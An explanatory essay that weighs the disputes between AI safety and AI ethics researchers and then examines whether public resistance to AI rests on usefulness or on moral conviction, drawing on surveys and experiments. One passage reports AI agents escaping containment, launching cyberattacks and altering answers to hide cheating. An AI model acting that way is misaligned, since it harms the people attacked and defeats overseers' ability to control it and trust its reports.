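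Researchers who study the present harms of AI usually call their field AI ethics. They began with systems that companies and governments were already using, and they study biased data, opaque decisions and who should be held responsible for the damage. When a system fails, they tend to look for an old inequality that the system has copied and spread, whereas safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal.

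The quarrel became much more public after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of *Nature* soon replied, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

Some advocates of rapid development make their own moral case. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen wrote that letting people die when faster AI development could have saved them is a form of murder. Others argue mainly about evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, begins "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world". The founders complain that the safety community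 has no standard argument for them to answer. Not all accelerationists oppose every slowdown. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to defend one in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

AI safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields. Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. This doesn't show that the two groups want different things, because people choose co-authors for many reasons, including working in the same place. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

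### How much do future people count?

If everyone who might ever live counts as much as people alive today, even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh almost anything else. Critics of this view think it leads to what Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice", in which people whom AI already treats unfairly must wait until researchers have dealt with a speculative disaster.

How much the weight given to future generations matters depends on a factual question, the size of the extinction risk. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected toll among the 8 billion people now alive is 8,000 deaths, and one would have to care a great deal about future generations to put that risk ahead of every present harm. If the chance is 10%, the expected toll is 800 million people now alive, and the argument for putting the risk first hardly needs to include future generations.

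Some critics reject the larger number because they see no evidence for it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the phenomena that would have to precede such a catastrophe, including "strategic misalignment", has appeared. That position was easier to defend in December 2025 than it is now. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). These incidents fell far short of extinction, but critics can no longer say that nothing of the kind has happened.

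People who agree on the number could still disagree about values. Someone may believe that society should first help the people it has already wronged, even if another project would save more lives. Ignoring future generations doesn't automatically lead to the ethics camp's priorities, since Bostrom also left them out when he argued for building superintelligence soon.

### Who may gamble with other people's lives?

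When Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, he wrote that AI companies were on track to "impose an unprecedented level of risk on society" (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). By using the word "impose", he accuses the companies of exposing people to risk without their consent. A patient can accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation, but a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. On this view, a smaller risk makes the wrong less serious but not acceptable.

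Bengio (2026) writes in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies in effect that risks are never exactly zero, but that the right choices can make them very small. Bengio presumably doesn't mean his statement quite literally, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is itself building AI. They probably disagree about how small a risk is acceptable and who should decide.

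Whether a careful company would reduce the risk by stopping is a factual question. If its rivals would build the same thing with less care, stopping spares nobody the risk. Amodei founded Anthropic on the belief that the overall danger would be lower with the company than without it. Someone who cares about consent can accept this, and prefer the more careful developer, but still object that people have no way to opt out of the danger that remains.

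### Is corporate power a harm in itself?

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies and governments to slow AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he didn't want the pace set by the head of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes a speech in which Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, includes the concentration of power among the ways AI is "already killing us today".

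The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks some market concentration is useful. He argues that careful monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead over its rivals and some market power. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect his views. His argument depends on predictions that the leader will have time to spare and will spend it on safety. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month to spare. Better evidence could settle whether Decker's predictions are right, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks elected governments should make decisions about safety however well the companies behave.

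Critics often also claim that companies talk about extinction to promote their products or to obtain rules that shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) replies that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders didn't invent the danger for profit. They could still profit from a danger they sincerely believe in, and a rule that protects the public may also protect Anthropic from competitors.

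### Would it matter if AI replaced us?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through reward, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. Most people who worry about extinction assume that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss, but Sutton is less sure. A person who values knowledge and happiness wherever they occur might not consider it a catastrophe if humanity's AI successors went on making discoveries and enjoying their lives.

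The value of a world of machines depends partly on whether AI can have experiences. If it can't, there would be nobody in that world to enjoy the discoveries. In Field's survey of AI experts, 57% agreed that some present or future AIs may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, and 21% disagreed. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports AI researchers' views on building AI that has experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers mean agreement, researchers averaged −0.70 on the statement that developers should never build such AI and 0.06 on the statement that developers should actively try. Members of the public averaged 0.20 on the first statement, leaning slightly towards never building it.

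Researchers are fairly relaxed about creating such minds but not very eager to do it. These questions don't cover whether researchers would object to being replaced by them. Someone can believe that the welfare of such minds matters and still object, just as many people believe that the welfare of dogs matters but would not want dogs to replace humans.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

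The distraction argument is the factual claim that comes up most often between the safety and ethics camps. Because it is a causal claim, researchers can test at least part of it. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), one version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distracts from the damage AI is doing now. The paper questions each step, suggesting for example that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

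In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants in each experiment to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,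 how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising their ratings on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings compared with the group that read nothing. The researchers tested many hypotheses, and some effects would look real by chance, so the last column gives p-values corrected for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

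| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
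| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The exception is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. In the third experiment, people in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

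Participants thought the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact if they occurred, which is odd given that one of them is human extinction. They may have given every serious harm a high score, leaving no room on the scale to rate extinction higher, or they may not have really pictured extinction. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how much more a person would give up to prevent one harm than the other.

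The experiments also didn't make participants choose between the two harms. A participant could rate both 9 out of 10, whereas a foundation that gives a grant to one researcher can't give the same money to another. Roytburg and Miller describe the critics' complaint as one about limited talent, funding and attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

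*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her version fits the evidence better, because the experiments are strong evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed supply of worry, but don't show whether legislators or funders do. Finding out would require following hearings and grants over time to see whether work on present harms shrank as interest in extinction grew. There is weak evidence that it didn't shrink much in research. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 conference papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, although nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in extinction.

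### To leave or to stay

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He had spent three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes both men and treats Coxon's choice as the one a good engineer should make.

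A month later Bengio urged researchers who prioritize safety to leave the leading companies. He said he wasn't judging those who stayed, and acknowledged that they had access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought the companies' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough. He also rejected the argument that the United States must beat China, or that one company must beat another, because in his view none of them was ready to build advanced AI safely.

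In November Amodei explained why Anthropic would continue developing AI. He considers a halt infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. He also proposed laws that would limit the speed of development and prevent AI from taking full control of its own improvement.

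Bengio and Amodei are both alarmed about AI, but their forecasts differ. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, while Bengio thinks no company is on course to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his view without arguing for it. If Amodei agreed with Bengio about the facts, then by his own account he would have to stop developing AI.

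Coxon and Hubinger are a better test because they agree about the danger, but their choices still don't reveal their values. Suppose an engineer believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% if she quits and 19% if she stays to work on safety. If she cares only about the outcome, she should stay. If she thinks it wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, she may quit anyway. But suppose she expects her resignation to alarm politicians enough to lower the chance to 18%. Then she should quit on either view, so an observer couldn't tell which one she held.

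Much of the argument that followed was about predictions like hers. In October Alexander was defending the sincerity of the companies' warnings, and soon afterwards he attacked what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". This is the idea that companies should stop, and worried employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander's view of what would have to be true for SURA to make sense. Some combination of these four claims would do:

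- Making superintelligence safe is close to hopeless, at least in a race.
- Racing to build it is wrong in itself.
- Racing uses up valuable time.
- Resignations help to raise awareness and bring about a pause.

Only the second of the four claims is moral. Mowshowitz adds that the list is incomplete, and that SURA might be a good idea even if all four were false.

Some of Alexander's opponents make arguments that don't depend on the moral claim. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) defends a unilateral pause in which one company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to other work, and starts again if nobody follows. He and Alexander could disagree about this even if they wanted the same future.

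In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more plainly moral objection. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, but if that fails he wants the most safety-conscious companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin replies that every faction believes it is the good one. He argues that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone acted that way, and that a world in which every faction races to get ahead of the bad guys is dangerous. In a response quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that he too favours "win-win bargaining" and that a mutual pause is his first choice. The two still disagree about what a person may do once bargaining has failed.

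Reports from people who left AI companies also point to beliefs, but about the companies rather than AI itself. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, interprets the interviews as showing that these people knew about the dangers when they joined, and that some joined because of them, but that they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Whether a chief executive will keep a promise is a factual question, even if breaking it is also a moral failing. But the eight didn't all leave for the same reason, and some objected to military work, which is at least partly a matter of principle.

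The dispute over working at these companies seems to be mostly about strategy and trust, but it also involves a real moral disagreement about taking part. The people involved may not be the best judges of how much each contributes. Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and someone with a good salary and interesting colleagues has strong reasons to find the case for staying persuasive.

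Few studies have measured the camps' values directly. Roytburg and Miller counted who writes papers with whom, and Field asked mostly about beliefs. Researchers could learn more by asking all three camps the kind of hypothetical question that Friis and Riley asked the public. For example, they could ask whether respondents would go ahead with building a system if the chance of extinction were 1%, a rival would build it if they didn't, and the machines would be conscious.

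## The case that public resistance depends on usefulness and performance

Most people know AI as something that answers their phone calls, drafts their emails or might take over part of their job. The practical view of public resistance is that they object mainly because they doubt that AI works well or helps them, and that they will object less as it improves. On this view, most people are like Ann, Ben and Cara, who would change their minds if the benefits and drawbacks changed, and only a few are consequence-insensitive like Dev.

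If public resistance to AI depends on usefulness and performance, people should accept the uses of AI that they find useful and safe, and their support should rise when they imagine a better AI. Both predictions are broadly true, but it is harder to show that usefulness and safety are the reason.

### Davis's model and its successors

The practical view grew out of research on office computers. Davis (1985) proposed the technology acceptance model in a doctoral thesis at MIT, hoping it would let designers find out whether people would accept a system before anyone installed it. The model explains use mainly by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort they think using it would take.

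*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) presents six questions on how useful people find a program and six on how easy they find it to use, and tests them on 152 users of four programs. In one study, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, compared with 0.45 for perceived ease of use. In another, the correlations with expected use were 0.85 and 0.59. Ease of use seemed to matter largely because it made a program more useful. People will tolerate a program that is hard to use if it does something they need, but ease of use alone gives them little reason to use one.

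Later models added social pressures. RealKM's *Extended technology acceptance model (TAM2)* lists whether use is voluntary, what people who matter to the user think, and how using the system affects the user's image. It also lists the quality of the system's output and its relevance to the job. A 2003 successor renamed usefulness "performance expectancy", which TheoryHub's *Performance expectancy* defines in almost the same words Davis used for usefulness.

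Concern about how they look to others can make people turn down help they know is useful. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. They could win a longer contract if an evaluator gave good feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, the workers followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse. Their reluctance was entirely practical, but a more accurate AI wouldn't necessarily have removed it.

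*The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that usefulness affected people's acceptance of AI indirectly, through their trust in it and their attitudes to it. Patients could therefore refuse even an excellent diagnostic system because they don't trust it.

### Using AI, relying on it and living with it

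Davis studied people who used a program themselves, but "accepting AI" can also mean handing a decision to it or approving of its spread through society. Usefulness to the individual matters most for attitudes toward using a program oneself.

Someone who uses a translation program can see whether it saves time and stop if it doesn't. If she lets an AI plan her holiday, she can't fully check its work, and it may favour hotels that pay to be recommended. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. She needs a reason to trust the system, or a way to make it explain its choices and to correct them. The problem is worse when a government office uses AI to decide whether she gets a benefit, because she didn't choose the system and probably can't opt out.

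A person considering AI's effects on society may think about employment, elections or energy use. She could believe that AI will help her own career but harm the labour market as a whole. One chatbot can raise all of these issues if it drafts her letters, advises her on a medical problem and replaces her neighbour at work.

Sales figures for a popular chatbot are therefore poor evidence that the public would accept an AI judge. To explain public resistance in general, the practical view needs evidence about uses of AI that people don't choose for themselves.

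### From algorithm aversion to a small reluctance

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" after experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. This seemed to show an irrational prejudice against machines. In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". The two findings are compatible, because people may expect a great deal of a machine until they see it fail.

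Surveys from the same period suggest that the objections varied with the task. About seven in ten Americans who didn't want to ride in a driverless car told the Pew Research Center (2017) that they didn't trust it, feared losing control or worried about safety. A good safety record could ease most of these concerns. People with doubts about robot caregivers often worried that even the most advanced machine could never provide human contact.

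These results are dated, since they predate chatbots and most of the systems in the experiments were simple forecasting tools. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found only a "small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI". An AI's capability was one of the characteristics that affected acceptance. The decline fits the practical view, under which reluctance should shrink as the technology improves, but people may also have got used to AI.

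### Support for automating 940 occupations

The best evidence for the practical view is Friis and Riley's survey, released as a Harvard working paper in October 2025. Each person rated about ten occupations. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations with today's AI to 58% with better and cheaper AI. Support for AI that assists human workers was already 94% and rose to nearly 96%.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits. About 12% of occupations remained off limits for this reason, including clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the blog Market Designer, gives the highest and lowest scores on the seven-point scale.

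| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

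People would let AI replace workers in some jobs before it is able to. The Harvard Business School AI Institute names cashiers and conveyor operators as examples. But AI could do more of the work of school psychologists and fraud examiners than people want it to.

Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations comes from doubts about performance, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. At first, 70% of occupations lacked public support for automation. With a better and cheaper AI, that share fell to 42%, so about two fifths of the resistant occupations gained support. If 12% of all occupations are morally off limits, that leaves about 30% that people don't want to automate even though they don't find doing so repugnant.

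The strength of the practical view depends largely on how one interprets this middle group. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by the Shanghai university SUFE, mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs for which technical advances weren't enough. Someone who can't believe that an AI would run a reactor safely still doubts its performance, and if the whole middle group is like this, the practical view covers 88% of occupations. But fear of catastrophic failure is unlikely to explain resistance to AI bakers. People may want bakers to keep their jobs, or may like knowing that a person made their bread.

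The percentages are also shares of occupations, not of workers or respondents, so cashiers and biostatisticians each count once even though there are far more cashiers. Each occupation received about 25 ratings, so occupations near the dividing line could easily have fallen on the other side. And because the imagined AI was both better and cheaper, the survey can't separate the effect of performance from that of price.

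Respondents didn't have to say whether they would accept the automation of their own jobs. "It's easy for respondents to say all this hypothetically," Riley says in the same article, and he expects people may be less comfortable when automation actually happens. The occupations the public wants to protect also tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately White and female workers, so the people who would lose their jobs to publicly acceptable automation often have less money to fall back on.

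A finer test would measure how much better the AI has to be before people accept it. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered such an experiment in May 2026, with about 1,500 American adults. They plan to measure the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost that would persuade people to accept AI in roles such as judging or controlling weapons, with or without human oversight. Respondents will also make a donation decision with real money. A person who accepts an AI judge once it makes half as many errors has a practical objection, even if only a large improvement can overcome it, whereas Dev would refuse at any level of performance.

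### Risk and benefit in 71 scenarios

German evidence points the same way. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2025) reports a survey of 1,100 people about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them on how likely, risky and useful they were, and on how positive or negative they seemed overall. The paper converts these ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

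The average overall rating was about −20, and only 16 of the 71 scenarios had a positive average. Average risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variance in the scenarios' average overall ratings. A scenario's usefulness counted for more than its danger, with standardized weights of roughly 0.7 for benefit and −0.5 for risk. Whether people expected a scenario to happen made no difference to its overall rating.

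| In ten years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | −5.9 | 25.9 | 18.1 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| creates valuable works of art that are traded for money | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| helps us to have better relationships | 32.5 | −33.8 | −31.6 |
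| decides about our death | 50.5 | −43.2 | −51.4 |

Medical diagnosis and driverless cars fit the practical view well. People consider both somewhat risky but like them because they find them useful.

Respondents rated the scenario in which AI helps people to have better relationships among the most useless, although such an AI would be useful almost by definition. Either they didn't believe that it could help, or they disliked the idea and marked it down on every scale. Similarly, art that sells is presumably useful to whoever buys it. If "useless" sometimes means "I don't like this", then ratings of benefit predict the overall rating partly because the two questions measure the same feeling. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that people gave quick, heuristic judgments, and the median respondent finished the survey in under ten minutes.

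### A hundred uses and five qualities

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tested whether risk and benefit are enough to explain public acceptance. Their 589 American participants matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. The study covered 100 actions, from using AI to plan a party to letting it decide asylum cases, and 20 of them concerned how people treat AI itself. Each participant saw 12 actions and, for each, ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 7.

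Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating, 6.01, and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest, 1.31. Of the people who rated the nuclear case, 94% called it risky and 8% saw a benefit.

Eriksson and colleagues tested how well the five qualities predicted such averages by fitting a model to 99 of the actions, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for all 100. The model accounted for 91.4% of the variance, compared with 69.6% when it used only risk and benefit. The version published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) also reports 91.4%.

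Costs and benefits therefore appear to provide about three quarters of the explanatory power, but the qualities overlap. People tended to see less benefit in actions they thought more unnatural (a correlation of −0.62), so some of the 69.6% may be due to unnaturalness. Separating these contributions would require knowing how well the other three qualities predict acceptability by themselves. Eriksson and colleagues also chose the five qualities from a list of twelve because they had predicted acceptability best in a pilot study, which makes strong results more likely.

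Usefulness mattered most for personal uses of AI, as Davis's model would suggest. For the 40 personal uses, the statistical model predicts that acceptability would be 2.7 points higher if everyone saw a benefit than if nobody did. For the 40 uses by organizations, the difference is only 1.1 points and not statistically significant. Unnaturalness, dishonesty and risk were much stronger predictors for these uses, and reduced accountability also mattered. So people seem to judge their own AI tools largely by how much they benefit from them, but to apply other standards when an employer or a court uses AI on them.

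### Why averages don't explain individuals

A model can predict the public's average ratings almost perfectly without explaining why people disagree. Suppose Maria and Tom each rate how acceptable they find an AI that schedules shifts and an AI that passes criminal sentences. Maria gives them 7 and 3, and Tom gives them 5 and 1, so the averages are 6 and 2. If both of them think sentencing is riskier, risk predicts the averages perfectly, but it doesn't explain why Maria rates both AIs two points higher than Tom does.

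In Eriksson and colleagues' data, differences between the actions account for 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. The other 63.3% comes from differences between people, including those who disagree about particular actions, and from random noise. A model that explains 91.4% of the differences between actions therefore explains only about a third of the variation in individual answers:

0.914 × 0.367 ≈ 0.335

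Eriksson and colleagues also report that their framework predicted individual judgments of actions left out of the model. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why people perceive the same use of AI differently. If Tom rejects AI scheduling because he thinks it's risky, we still have to explain why he thinks so and Maria doesn't.

Brauner and colleagues tried to answer that question by averaging each person's ratings across scenarios and looking for traits that predicted them. Older people saw more risk and less benefit, but age, gender, comfort with technology and readiness to use AI together explained only about 6% of the differences in perceived risk, 10% in perceived benefit and 7% in overall attitude.

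A further problem with the 91.4% is that people who already dislike a use of AI may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to justify their dislike. The attitude would then produce the perceived qualities, rather than result from them. To address this, Eriksson and colleagues divided each action's raters into those who found it acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, calculated how often each group ticked a quality, and gave the two groups equal weight. An unpopular action could then no longer look risky merely because most of its raters were opponents.

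On this stricter test, the five qualities accounted for 46.6% of the variance in acceptability. Only part of that supports the practical view, because three of the five qualities aren't about risk or benefit. But the test probably removes some real effects along with the false ones. If an action is unpopular because most people sincerely see no benefit in it, giving equal weight to the minority who do see one hides part of the reason. The groups could also be tiny, since each action had about 70 ratings and hardly anyone can have approved of AI control over nuclear weapons. The qualities clearly have some predictive power that doesn't come from one side outnumbering the other, but the 91.4% figure doesn't show how much of public opinion they cause.

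### Agreement on risk, disagreement on benefit

In the same comparison, supporters and opponents differed more about which actions were beneficial than about which were risky. Across the 100 actions, the share of supporters who called an action risky had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of opponents who did. The two sides therefore put the actions in roughly the same order of risk, even if opponents saw more risk in all of them. The correlations were 0.66 for reduced accountability, 0.59 for dishonesty and 0.55 for unnaturalness, but only 0.20 for benefit.

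A person who accepts AI therapy and one who rejects it may thus both consider it riskier than AI grocery shopping, but disagree about whether it does any good. If so, safety measures alone won't make them agree. Developers would have to show the person who rejects AI therapy what it achieves. Brauner and colleagues' finding that perceived benefit affects people's judgments of AI more than perceived risk does would give developers some reason to try.

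The correlation of 0.20 has other possible explanations. Participants ticked a box if the action "creates benefit to someone", which sounds like a factual question that even a determined opponent could answer yes to. An opponent who leaves it blank may doubt that the therapy works, or may think, as Andrew Huberman does, that comfort from a machine isn't a real benefit. The first is a disagreement about facts and the second is about values. Supporters may also have ticked the box for almost every action they approved of. Their answers would then vary little, and the correlation would be low even if nobody disagreed very deeply.

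### Does experience make people more accepting?

If people resist AI because they underestimate it, trying it should make them more accepting. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it in general, although the correlation was a modest 0.22. For experience with a particular action, the typical correlation with acceptance of that action was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organizations. People with experience also tended to see more benefit and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. Changes in these perceptions could account for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance.

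The 2026 version treats this as one way attitudes change. But each person took the survey only once, so it couldn't measure changes in attitude. People who like the idea of an AI assistant are more likely to get one, which would produce the same correlation even if using it had no effect on their attitudes.

The figures for organizations are mild evidence that experience itself makes some difference. Employees often can't choose whether their company uses AI to write schedules or handle customers, so if the link came entirely from people trying what they already liked, it should be much weaker there. It is weaker, but it doesn't disappear. A study that gave AI tools to a random half of a workforce and followed everyone's opinions for a year would be far more convincing.

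### Resistance that grows as AI improves

The practical view holds that people resist AI for practical reasons and that their resistance will fade as AI improves. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. An accountant who objects to AI because it makes mistakes should object less once it stops making them. But if she objects because it might take her job, she has more to fear as it becomes more accurate.

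*Fortune*'s *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 30% of the workers who admitted to sabotage gave fear for their jobs as their main motive. Among Gen Z workers, 44% admitted to sabotage. Some had refused to use the company's tools or had deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. But the survey defined sabotage broadly enough to include putting company information into unapproved public AI tools, and many of the people who did this may have objected only to the AI their employer had bought.

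People's fear of losing their jobs to AI is based on a forecast, which progress in AI may confirm. If it does, the remedy would have to be something other than a better product, such as guaranteed employment or a share of the gains.

Many people are also still reluctant to use AI after years of improvement. Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* cites a Gallup report in which 64% of American adults said they planned to avoid using AI for "as long as possible". Some of them may be waiting for it to become more reliable, while others may be avoiding it because it is already so capable.

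## The case that public opposition is a moral conviction

On the moral view of public resistance to AI, opponents first react to AI as wrong and find practical reasons afterwards. If so, people who still avoid AI after years of improvement may never have objected to its performance, and neither a better product nor a good answer to their arguments will win them over. There is fairly good evidence that many opponents regard AI as a matter of right and wrong, but much weaker evidence that their moral reaction came before their practical reasons.

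### Judgment first, reasons second

The theory behind the moral view is Haidt's social intuitionist model. Suppose Nadia learns that a chatbot wrote the eulogy at her uncle's funeral. She feels at once that this was wrong. When her cousin asks why, she looks for reasons and says the chatbot might have got her uncle's life wrong. Her reasons affect her cousin mainly by stirring a feeling in him, and he may adopt her view without any reasons because he respects her. Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way past a first reaction, or come to feel differently after imagining someone else's position, but he thinks both are uncommon. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* repeats his claim that moral reasoning works more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge seeking the truth.

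That paper also offers an evolutionary explanation. Trusting a cheat harmed our ancestors more than wrongly suspecting an honest partner did, so people may have evolved to treat anything irregular as a possible moral violation. This could explain why people so quickly feel that a eulogy written by a chatbot is wrong. But it doesn't predict which uses of AI will provoke this reaction and which, like an automated file clerk, will repel hardly anyone.

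The best-known evidence for the model is "moral dumbfounding", in which people stick to a moral judgment although they can't defend it. In 2000 Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about several stories, including the one about the brother and sister and one about a laboratory worker who cooks and eats a piece of a human body due to be burned. The interviewer politely challenged every reason the students gave. Students who could argue sensibly about whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife struggled to defend their judgments about the harmless stories.

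Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this interpretation in 2015. They asked people whether they believed that the brother and sister would come to no harm, and many didn't. Others thought that sex between siblings was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if an interviewer who only counts harm won't accept it. After excluding both groups, Royzman and colleagues found almost nobody who was truly dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people often don't apply such principles consistently to other cases, as one would expect if they had found the principle after making the judgment.

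The dispute matters for AI because the surveys described below also ask people to accept an unlikely supposition. Even if dumbfounding is real, it is a slightly odd model for opposition to AI. Haidt and his colleagues wrote their stories so that nobody would be harmed, whereas AI has already harmed people, and its opponents can usually give reasons for their view.

### Values that people refuse to trade

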